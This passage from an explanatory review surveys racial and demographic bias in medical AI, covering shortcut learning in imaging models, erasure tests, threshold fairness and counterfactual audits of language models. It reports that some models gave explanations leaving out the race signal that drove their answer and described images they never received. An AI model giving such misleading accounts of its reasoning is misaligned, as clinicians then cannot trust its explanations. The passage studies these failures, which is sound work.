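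In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to other hospitals. The study suggests that the models predicted race indirectly, by detecting other characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups.

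### How the image was taken

Some of those characteristics may have nothing to do with the body. Patients who can stand usually have their chest X-rays taken from behind, while staff often use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to get up from the front. The two views look different, so if one racial group more often arrives through the emergency department, more of its X-rays will be portable ones and the view will help to predict race.

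Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical factors of this kind affect how well models recognise race. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that models underdiagnosed (called sick patients healthy) Black, Hispanic, female and younger patients, and those on Medicaid, more often than others. Lotter narrowed the racial gap in underdiagnosis by accounting for the x-ray view, setting a separate decision threshold for each view without using the patient's race.

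Image settings are probably not the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still detect race when all the images came from one machine or one hospital. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that a model could identify race from only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. Those counts could reflect exposure and processing, or how much of the X-rays the body tissue absorbed.

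*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. It bases this on a description of the differences between images that a classifier had labelled White and images it had labelled Asian, each with more than 95% confidence. This comparison can show which visible features are associated with race, but not how much each one contributes to the classifier's accuracy.

### Beer, beans and tumour markers

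A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the available data but is not the medical sign the model is meant to detect. Shortcuts need not involve race. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knee X-rays do not show what patients eat or drink, and the researchers traced the predictions to confounding variables that could be detected in the images. The beer model ranks patients about as well as the caesarean calculator, so a respectable AUC is not evidence that a model has detected a medical sign.

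More plausible predictions can have the same fault. Pathology models predict molecular markers from images of stained tumour tissue. These markers help doctors choose a drug and normally require a laboratory test. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood and colleagues (2026) found that the models were less accurate within groups of patients who shared a related feature. Many markers occur together, so a model could predict one from signs of another. In bowel cancer, for instance, mutations in the BRAF gene are more common in tumours with faulty DNA repair, which changes how the tissue looks.

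Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of tumours have the repair fault, and that the BRAF mutation occurs in half of those and in 5% of the rest. A model that detects only the repair fault will flag 64% of the tumours with the mutation and 8% of those without it, for an AUC of 0.78. If the tumours all have the fault, or all lack it, its AUC is 0.5. The model misclassifies patients who have one abnormality but not the other, and these are the patients for whom a separate BRAF test matters most.

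### Encoding a signal and relying on it

A model encodes an attribute if someone can read it from the model's internal state, and relies on the attribute if removing or altering it changes the model's predictions. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race, but their experiments did not test this. They trained networks to predict race, whereas developers train diagnostic networks to find disease.

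Researchers usually use a probe to test whether an image model encodes race. The model first converts the picture into a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and then makes its diagnosis from that list. Researchers freeze this first stage and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict race from the numbers. A high AUC means the numbers contain information about race in a form a simple classifier can use.

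Researchers need a comparison to interpret that figure. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a study by Ben Glocker and colleagues of 127,118 chest X-rays, in which the features in a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) differed significantly between Asian and Black patients and between men and women. But in related work, models trained only to detect disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned to use race in diagnosing X-rays because it was never trained on them. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, take this similarity as a sign that the disease models had learned little or no racial shortcut.

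A probe cannot show reliance, because a model may carry information that its diagnosis ignores. Researchers therefore try to erase the attribute and see what happens. The simplest method takes the average feature vector in each group and subtracts one from the other, which gives a direction d in the space of features. For each image, they remove the part of the vector x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · d)d, with d scaled to length 1

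Suppose a model summarises each image in two numbers, which average (3, 5) in one group and (1, 5) in the other. The averages differ only in the first number, so erasure sets that number to zero for every image. The researchers then retrain the disease classifier on the second number. If the original classifier used only the second number, accuracy stays the same, and the model encoded the group without relying on it.

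In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on six models, using the Boston collection. They removed 24 attributes one at a time and measured how each removal affected the detection of 10 chest findings.

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Average loss of diagnostic AUC when erased |
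|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Race was easier to detect than heart failure but mattered less than a tenth as much. How strongly an attribute was encoded did little to predict the loss. The association between the attribute and the finding in the hospital's records was a better predictor, explaining about half of the variation. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, so a classifier that detects those signs will use features that also indicate heart failure.

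This is good evidence that these classifiers make little use of race in the ways the method can detect. The erasure is linear, so it removes only information that a weighted sum could pick up. Afterwards, a small neural network could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear method, and sex and race still mattered least. But they tested simple classifiers on frozen features, whereas hospitals often use models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on the task at hand. A fine-tuned model could learn to use the racial information that the erasure left behind.

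### A gap that may be mostly chance

Kim and colleagues also tested whether erasing race would make the models equally accurate for all four racial groups. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. They concluded that the gap does not come from any linear use of race.

There may not be much of a gap to explain. Each group's AUC comes from a limited number of patients, so the best and worst of four groups will almost always differ, even for a model that works equally well for everyone. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a typical gap of 0.060 for their models in the same Boston collection, compared with 0.046 expected from chance alone. Kim and colleagues accept that the small groups add noise. Averaged across findings, their AUCs for the four groups ranged only from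 0.752 to 0.767.

### Changing the encoding and measuring errors

MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, which found that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers took this as a sign that the models might be using demographic shortcuts, but another difference between the models could have caused both.

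Shortcut testing, which Brown, Tomasev and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by training a series of models to diagnose a disease while encoding an attribute, such as age or race, more or less strongly. If fairness worsens as the encoding gets stronger, a shortcut is the likely reason. The method requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model, which an outside auditor of a commercial product rarely has. Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute may also change other features it uses, so the encoding may not be the only cause of a difference in fairness.

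Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age together from the features of two foundation models and measured underdiagnosis in the Stanford collection. Patients under 40 were underdiagnosed more often than the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

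The results for race were less clear. The Black–White gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first model, but the confidence interval included no change. With the second model, the gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. Each result is based on three training runs. Erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex from the second model almost perfectly (AUC 0.994) and race to some extent (0.67, down from 0.80). The study shows that erasing demographics can reduce unequal errors between age groups, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true for race. Because the researchers erased all three attributes at once, the study also can't show which erasure caused the reduction.

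Kim and colleagues had found no reduction in age gaps after erasing age and two heart conditions. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, while Askari and Golnari compared errors at a threshold. Erasure can shift one group's scores up or down without changing how well the model ranks patients within that group.

A simpler approach is to alter the image before the model receives it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on the Boston X-rays after cropping them to a box around the lungs, blacking out everything outside the lungs, or adjusting the contrast. They then probed the network for race and also tested it on the Stanford X-rays. The figures are AUCs.

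| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Boston | Diagnosis, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Blacking out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race a little harder to read at Stanford with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference in Boston. They say cropping reduces racial shortcut learning, but their probe measured only how strongly the network encoded race, so the study doesn't show whether the network used race before cropping or stopped using it afterwards. Even without any image preparation, the AUC for race was only 0.64, far below the 0.94 or more that Gichoya and colleagues achieved. Networks trained to find disease seem to hold much less readable information about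 race than the images do.

### Shortcut or real biology

Erasing an attribute can reduce accuracy for two possible reasons. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more common in old people, so a model may give high scores to any eye that looks old. But glaucoma and ageing also change the same part of the eye, the optic disc, so erasing age may remove real signs of glaucoma. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) calls the first reason a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to distinguish them.

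The test pairs each patient who has the disease with one who does not, of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Among these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, so a shortcut has nothing to work with. Sharma retrains the classifier on the matched patients and erases age and sex again. If accuracy still falls, the disease and the demographic attributes must share visual features. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, so Sharma subtracts the average loss from a sham erasure:

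excess loss = loss from erasing real age and sex − average loss after shuffling age and sex between patients

The final figure is an average over 20 different sets of pairs.

Sharma applied the test to six foundation models in 12 combinations of model, disease and data set. Before matching, erasing age and sex reduced the AUC in all 12, by 0.008 to 0.090. After matching, the excess loss was close to zero, and Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all of the original losses. Matching on age alone left a small but consistent loss in four combinations, including all three for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. These losses disappeared once the pairs also had the same sex, so an auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology.

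The conclusion is firmer for the chest X-rays than for the eye data. Sharma checked the test by planting an overlap of known size. In the chest data, a planted overlap that raised the ordinary loss from 0.023 to 0.048 produced an excess of 0.010, while the real excess was under 0.001. In the larger eye data set, a planted overlap that raised the ordinary loss from 0.022 to 0.081 produced an excess of only 0.004. Sharma puts the test's resolution at 0.005, because a planted age shortcut sometimes caused false alarms of that size. The test could therefore have missed a real overlap large enough to explain the whole original loss of 0.022 in that eye data set. The test is weak here because the retrained classifier can use other, correlated features to recover much of what the erasure removed. The test did not detect a second kind of planted overlap, which was spread across such features.

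The smaller eye data set, PAPILA, had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. For one model, the excess varied by almost 0.05 depending on which patients Sharma happened to pair, so these results are also too imprecise to show small differences.

PAPILA shows how a model can come to rely more on a shortcut without a change in its overall accuracy. The data set's healthy volunteers were younger than its glaucoma patients. When Sharma fine-tuned a model on it, the AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and the AUC on age-matched eyes fell. On the larger data set, where patients and controls were closer in age, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and most of the gain remained after age matching.

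An attribute that the test flags as a "shortcut" may still be worth using. Glaucoma is more common in older people, for example, and doctors take age into account. Defenders of race-based prediction would make the same argument for any attribute that improves a forecast. In PAPILA, however, the age gap came partly from the choice of volunteers, so a model that learned it would overestimate risk for healthy older people elsewhere. The test cannot distinguish this kind of shortcut from a real difference in risk.

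Sharma's study also doesn't answer the question about race, because it matched patients only on age and sex, neither eye data set records ethnicity, and the pairs could still differ in hospital or X-ray machine. Someone could extend the method to race using the Boston or Stanford images, but they would also have to match patients on age, sex and how the image was taken, which would leave fewer pairs in groups that are already small.

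### Equal ranking and unequal errors

A model can also treat groups differently even when it ranks patients equally accurately in every group. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this in 117 chest X-ray models, each pairing one of nine image encoders (the networks that produce the feature vectors) with a classifier for one of 13 findings. Each model used one decision threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in the validation data.

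No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either the Boston hospital or Stanford. But in Boston, 107 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in false positive rate, the share of people without a finding whom the model flags. The typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 per 100 X-rays, compared with about 4 expected by chance. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant difference, and the typical gap was 6, compared with 3 expected by chance.

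When the researchers pooled patients from both hospitals instead of analysing each hospital separately, 40 models appeared to have a racial difference in AUC, because the hospitals serve different mixes of patients. But the racial difference in false positives remained significant in 88 models even when the researchers compared only patients at the same hospital, of similar age and with the same X-ray view. So the view, which Lotter identified as important, does not seem to explain all of that difference. Pretraining encoders on racially balanced data did not change the pattern, and even an encoder with random, untrained weights produced it.

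Suppose a model's scores in group A average 0 for healthy people and 1.5 for sick people, with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, everyone's score is shifted down by 0.5.

| Group and threshold | AUC | Healthy people flagged | Sick people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.7 | 0.86 | 24% | 79% |
| B, 0.7 | 0.86 | 12% | 62% |
| B, 0.2 | 0.86 | 24% | 79% |

At the shared threshold of 0.7, group B has fewer false alarms and more missed cases. The real data looked similar. Among Boston patients under 40 without a finding, the models typically flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. They caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, which had fewer false alarms in groups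 where it missed disease more often.

The lack of a significant difference in AUC does not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In Boston, the typical test could detect only differences above about 0.08, which would be large. It also does not show whether the models rely on race, because a model that subtracted 0.5 from the score of every patient it recognised as group B would have the same AUC within each group as one that ignored race. The models were simple classifiers on frozen features with a threshold chosen for research, so fine-tuned models at thresholds that doctors use might behave differently.

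### Whether separate thresholds bring race back

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers who find a racial difference in errors should examine the threshold before they retrain the model. In the invented example, lowering group B's threshold to 0.2 makes the error rates equal. The image model still receives only pixels, but the decision now depends on the patient's recorded race. Flagging people in B whose score exceeds 0.2 is the same as adding 0.5 to their scores and keeping the threshold at 0.7:

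score > 0.2 is equivalent to score + 0.5 > 0.7

The 0.5 is a race coefficient. It has the same practical difficulties as the one in the kidney equation, and it needs its own justification, which depends on why group B's scores are lower.

The model may score group B too low by mistake, for example because B's images more often come from a machine that makes disease look fainter. Two patients with the same risk would then get different scores, and a separate threshold for B would correct the error. Or group B may have less disease. If the odds of disease in B were a little under half those in A, a perfectly calibrated model that took the group into account would produce exactly the shift in the example. Lowering B's threshold would then equalise error rates by flagging people at lower risk, as in the lung cancer example.

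Checking calibration within each group would help distinguish the two cases. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, the shared threshold already treats patients at equal risk the same way. Lotfinia and colleagues did not report calibration, and they say that a significant difference does not make a model unfair. Disease frequency does vary in these data, where Kim and colleagues found that the share of Boston X-rays with a given finding differed by up to 20 percentage points between racial groups.

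When a racial gap has a technical cause, correcting it may not require using race. Lotter reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. These thresholds depend on the view instead of race, much as cystatin C replaced race with a measurement, so a hospital can apply them to every patient, even if their race was not recorded. But Lotfinia and colleagues found differences within a single view, which suggests that such thresholds would leave some of the gap. They did not test any method of adjusting thresholds, and they call for research on whether separate thresholds for each group would remove the differences without harming any group.

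## Language models given a patient's race

A language model such as GPT-5 writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers fit its billions of internal weights to an enormous collection of text and then train it further to give useful answers. A doctor can paste in a patient's notes and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Unlike an equation with a race coefficient, a language model has no single number that anyone can look up to see how race changes the result. The word "Black" in the notes, or a first name that suggests the patient is Black, alters many internal quantities at once, and its effect on the answer depends on the rest of the case.

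Language models also explain their answers in writing. A model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and the explanation may leave out the factor that decided the answer, even though it reads like an account of the model's reasoning. Evaluators therefore change the input to see whether the answer changes, or they examine the model's internal state.

Some harmful associations come from past medical practice. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, for example, reviewers found racial bias in ChatGPT's advice on estimating kidney function. Some models have repeated the old race coefficient for this estimate as fact.

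### Changing only the patient's race

The standard test is to give a model the same case several times, changing only the patient's race. The largest such study, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

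An earlier, smaller version of the study suggests that race mattered much less than some other labels. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 cases and 432,000 answers. The table gives some of the statistically significant changes, compared with the same case without a label.

| Label | Recommendation | Model | Change in score |
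|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Urgent care | Llama 3.1 70B | +2.7% |
| High income | More tests | Qwen 2 72B | +7.4% |
| Homeless | Hospital admission | Phi 3.5 mini | +13.6% |
| Transgender man | Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | +40.6% |
| Homeless | Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | +73.3% |

Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five of the nine models added a mental health assessment, and found no clinical reason for one. But in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues print, the label "heterosexual" had the same effect as "gay" or "bisexual". One of these four patients had a back injury from lifting a heavy box. The models may have been responding partly to the mention of sexuality itself, since notes about back pain rarely include it.

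Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one can't separate the effect of adding any label from the effect of the particular label. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) has this limitation because it adds one phrase about the patient to a case that otherwise has none. Comparing a patient labelled Black with one labelled White avoids the problem.

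### Answers that change by themselves

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" in front of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from the answer without a description. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers did not report how many answers would have changed if they had asked the same question again. Their software also made the patient 45 when the question didn't open with an age, even if the question was about a newborn.

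*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this background rate, which is how often a model's decisions change between identical runs. The researchers ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared the runs in pairs. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

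A low rate of changed answers does not show that a model is fair, either. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the model says yes with probability p₁ for one group and p₂ for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected share of changed answers = average background rate + (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model offers an opioid to 50% of White patients and 40% of otherwise identical Black patients, the background rates of changed answers are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The 10-point racial difference adds only 0.1², or 1 percentage point, so 50% of answers change when the patient's race is changed. An auditor who looked only at that figure would probably miss the difference. But among 1,000 pairs of patients, the model would on average offer an opioid to only the White patient in 300 pairs and only the Black patient in 200. Auditors should therefore count the changes in each direction as well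 as the total.

### Pain treatment in 2026

Pain treatment is a natural subject for this test because American studies have repeatedly found that doctors give less pain relief to Black patients than to White patients, and a model could learn this pattern from medical text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated racial groups differently in a 2021 test called Q-Pain.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations and collected 58,080 answers. They used six cases of their own and, for 17 of the configurations, 50 cases from Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stated or suggested through a name. They compared the answers for every other identity with those for a White man in the same case.

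After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant. The table gives approximate results for the Q-Pain cases. Its last column shows how much the configurations differed from one another when the patient was a White man.

| Outcome | Largest difference from a White man | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | 0.17 points | 7.5 to 8.3 |
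| Offered an opioid | 10 percentage points | 74% to 100% |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 6% to 93% |

A patient's treatment therefore depended far more on which model the hospital had chosen than on the patient's race. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3, running on different software and at different numerical precisions, recommended the high dose for 6% and 31% of White men. A hospital would need to test the exact system it uses, but this need not be expensive, as the answers Young and Matthews bought from commercial services cost under $15.

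Six differences were significant when the correction covered only comparisons within a single configuration, and all six were toward higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's. The tendency was weaker when only a name indicated race. Developers may have trained models to take particular care when a prompt states a patient's race, but nobody has tested that explanation.

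Leaving the patient's own pain rating out of the cases and using more than one name per group kept the researchers from drawing false conclusions. In a pilot that included the rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers, and those answers could not reveal bias. Later, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and almost none from the other, Todd Walsh. With only one name per group, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of a name for a racial difference.

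The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids, where the data could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in the Q-Pain cases. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left almost no room to offer one more often to other patients, though they could have done so less often. The commercial models were small or older (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

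Studies of other tasks have found larger differences. Young and Matthews cite one in which the accuracy of 12 models on medical questions varied by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. They also cite a study of emergency triage that compared the models' decisions with what happened to the patients. Labels for homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but labels for race did not. Since some of these labels are more common in Black patients' records, a model that ignored race could still give Black patients lower priority on average.

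### A feature for Black patients in Gemma 2

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for representations of race in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion weights). As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers. These are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts the list into a much longer one, here with about 16,000 entries, only a few of which are active at a time. The entries are called features, and researchers work out what each one represents by finding the text that activates it most.

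Researchers ran hospital discharge summaries from Black and White patients through two language models and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each summary. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from those values. In both models, the feature with the most weight responded to "African American". On its own, this feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

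The feature responded to words for Black identity and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to "cocaine", "incarceration", gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

As with the image models, finding race in a model's internal state shows only that the model encodes it. To test reliance, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays:

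new value = old value + α × highest value of any feature

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers prompted the model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then give its reasoning. For comparison, they also strengthened a feature linked to White patients.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Answers stating that race | Change in share predicted belligerent |
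|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | 100% | +0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | 80% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | 78% | +0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | 100% | +0.09 |

An increase of 0.80 means that the model changed its prediction to "belligerent" for a net 80 in every 100 patients. It is doubtful that the experiment changed only the patient's race, as Ahsan and Wallace describe it, because the same feature also responds to prison and violence. Strengthening it may therefore have suggested a criminal past too. The experiment shows that the model links race with prison and violence and that this link can affect its answers, but the effect would probably be smaller if a doctor simply wrote "Black" in the notes.

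### Explanations that leave out race

Ahsan and Wallace searched the models' reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none, even though the prompt had made the models state the patient's race just before. In one example, the smaller model first answered that the patient was not at risk. After the researchers strengthened the feature, the model described the patient as African American and at risk, and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as the reasons. A doctor who read only that explanation would have no reason to suspect that race had influenced the answer.

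The models gave their reasoning after the answer, so it could only justify a decision they had already made. Newer models often write their reasoning first, so it can influence the answer and may be more informative. Still, this experiment is a clear reason not to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that race had no effect.

Asking a model directly about bias is not much better. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment only when the patient had a social label. They classed the bias as explicit in 30 cases, where the model openly used the label to justify its recommendation. When questioned, the model reversed 20 of those 30 recommendations and 4 of the other 10. The reversals show that the recommendations were unstable, but a model may also change its answer because the question implies that it made a mistake. Its explanation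 is more generated text, produced without special access to what caused the first answer.

### Removing the feature

If one feature carries a harmful association, setting that feature to zero might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, asking the models to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition and model | Original model | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
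|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than instructing the model. For more realistic tasks, the researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of each condition. For Black patients, the odds of a "yes" were about 16% higher for cocaine abuse, 20% higher for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 67% higher for fibroids. The researchers also asked whether to offer pain medication in the Q-Pain cases. The smaller model was slightly more likely to offer it to Black patients than to white patients, and the larger model was slightly less likely to.

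For these five tests, the researchers removed every feature that seemed related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This made no difference in three tests and only slightly reduced the racial gap in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but in the fifth, on cocaine, the instruction overcorrected and made a "yes" more likely for White patients.

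An earlier study from the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, February 2025), suggests why removal may be difficult. The researchers copied part of the internal state of another open model, OLMo-7B, while it processed "The patient is Male", and inserted it while the model was generating a different fictional patient. A strong enough change in a single middle layer, at the last fragment of the disease's name, made every generated patient male. Information about race was spread over several words and over both early and middle layers. Changing one layer had less effect than for gender, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

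But removing race features from five layers of the Gemma models did not help, so the spread across layers can't be the whole explanation. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, race may be entangled with medical concepts. Erasing race completely could then remove information the model needs, much as erasing age from an eye model might remove real signs of glaucoma.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues argue in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) that evaluators of medical models should examine internal features as well as answers. In 11 open models, they found single features that identified broad categories of disease, and steering a model along these features' directions affected its diagnoses. The Gemma study supports using such features to find associations worth investigating, but so far they are less useful for removing bias than a sentence in the prompt.

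### Correct answers without the image

Evaluators can vary a patient's race, which should often make no difference to a model's answer, or remove an input that should make a large difference, such as an image. Many language models now accept images, and developers test them on medical questions that combine a short case history with an X-ray, a photograph or a microscope slide. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models such questions from two medical journals, with and without the images.

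| Questions | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without image |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

A case history contains real information, and a good doctor could also answer some of the questions in the first two rows without the picture, so those results are not necessarily evidence of a fault. The third row is more troubling because clinicians chose those questions because they judged them impossible to answer from the text alone, and guessing among five options would give 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want from it.

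To find the source of the correct guesses, Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the model had probably inferred the answer from the combination of options or memorized the question during training. With the image, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easier to rule out.

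In another test, they replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A fall that large suggests the model often failed to revise its answer when the image changed, though the new images may also have been harder to read. Some models also justified correct answers by describing details of images they had never received. As with the belligerence predictions, neither the answer nor the explanation showed what information the model had used.

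Later models may still be vulnerable to cues in the text. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a case of a woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a cough. GPT-5.4-mini changed its diagnosis when the researchers added her race or ethnicity, even though it had the images. The example was hand-picked, so it does not show how often such changes happen, and a single change could be random.

### When a different answer is justified

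The race test counts any consistent change as a problem, including changes that are medically reasonable. Race can help predict how likely a patient is to have a disease, especially before doctors have done many tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease affects 4% of one group and 1% of another, and that a patient's symptoms multiply the odds of disease by 10. The chance of disease is then 29% in the first group and 9% in the second, which could justify a different next test. If a laboratory result multiplies the odds by another 100, the chances become 98% and 91%, and both patients need treatment.

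Changing a list of possible diagnoses because of a patient's race is easier to defend than changing the treatment for a known diagnosis. One of Young and Matthews's cases was a painful crisis in sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Because the case already included the diagnosis, the patient's race added no information about the disease and was no reason to treat the pain differently.

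The wording of the question matters too. Ahsan and Wallace counted it as bias when a model more often classified Black women as at risk of fibroids, because they wanted it to use only the evidence in each patient's notes. But the prompt asked whether the patient was "at risk", and fibroids are more common among Black women. Someone who accepts the welfare argument for race-based prediction could call the higher estimate correct, at least if it matched the real difference, though this defence is much harder to make for belligerence.

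Researchers have used both people and language models to make these judgements. Omar and colleagues used two physicians, who reviewed only cases where the models had changed their answers. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify stereotypes in explanations, and no clinician checked its decisions. Human reviewers do not always agree. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged about a third of GPT-4o's answers to deliberately provocative questions to be biased, but differed significantly when they sorted the answers into detailed categories.

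Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a protocol that lists, before a model is tested, the combinations of patient characteristic and medical task for which a difference in its responses would be defensible, and in which direction. It also requires a clinician who is not one of the authors to review the range of acceptable actions for each case. They have not yet used the protocol to estimate bias in any model. Fixing the list in advance prevents auditors from finding a medical excuse for whatever result they get, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that the reviewers share. For example, a clinician who had learned the old equation for estimating kidney function could have listed a higher estimate for Black patients as justified.

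## Discrimination law and the kidney equation lawsuits

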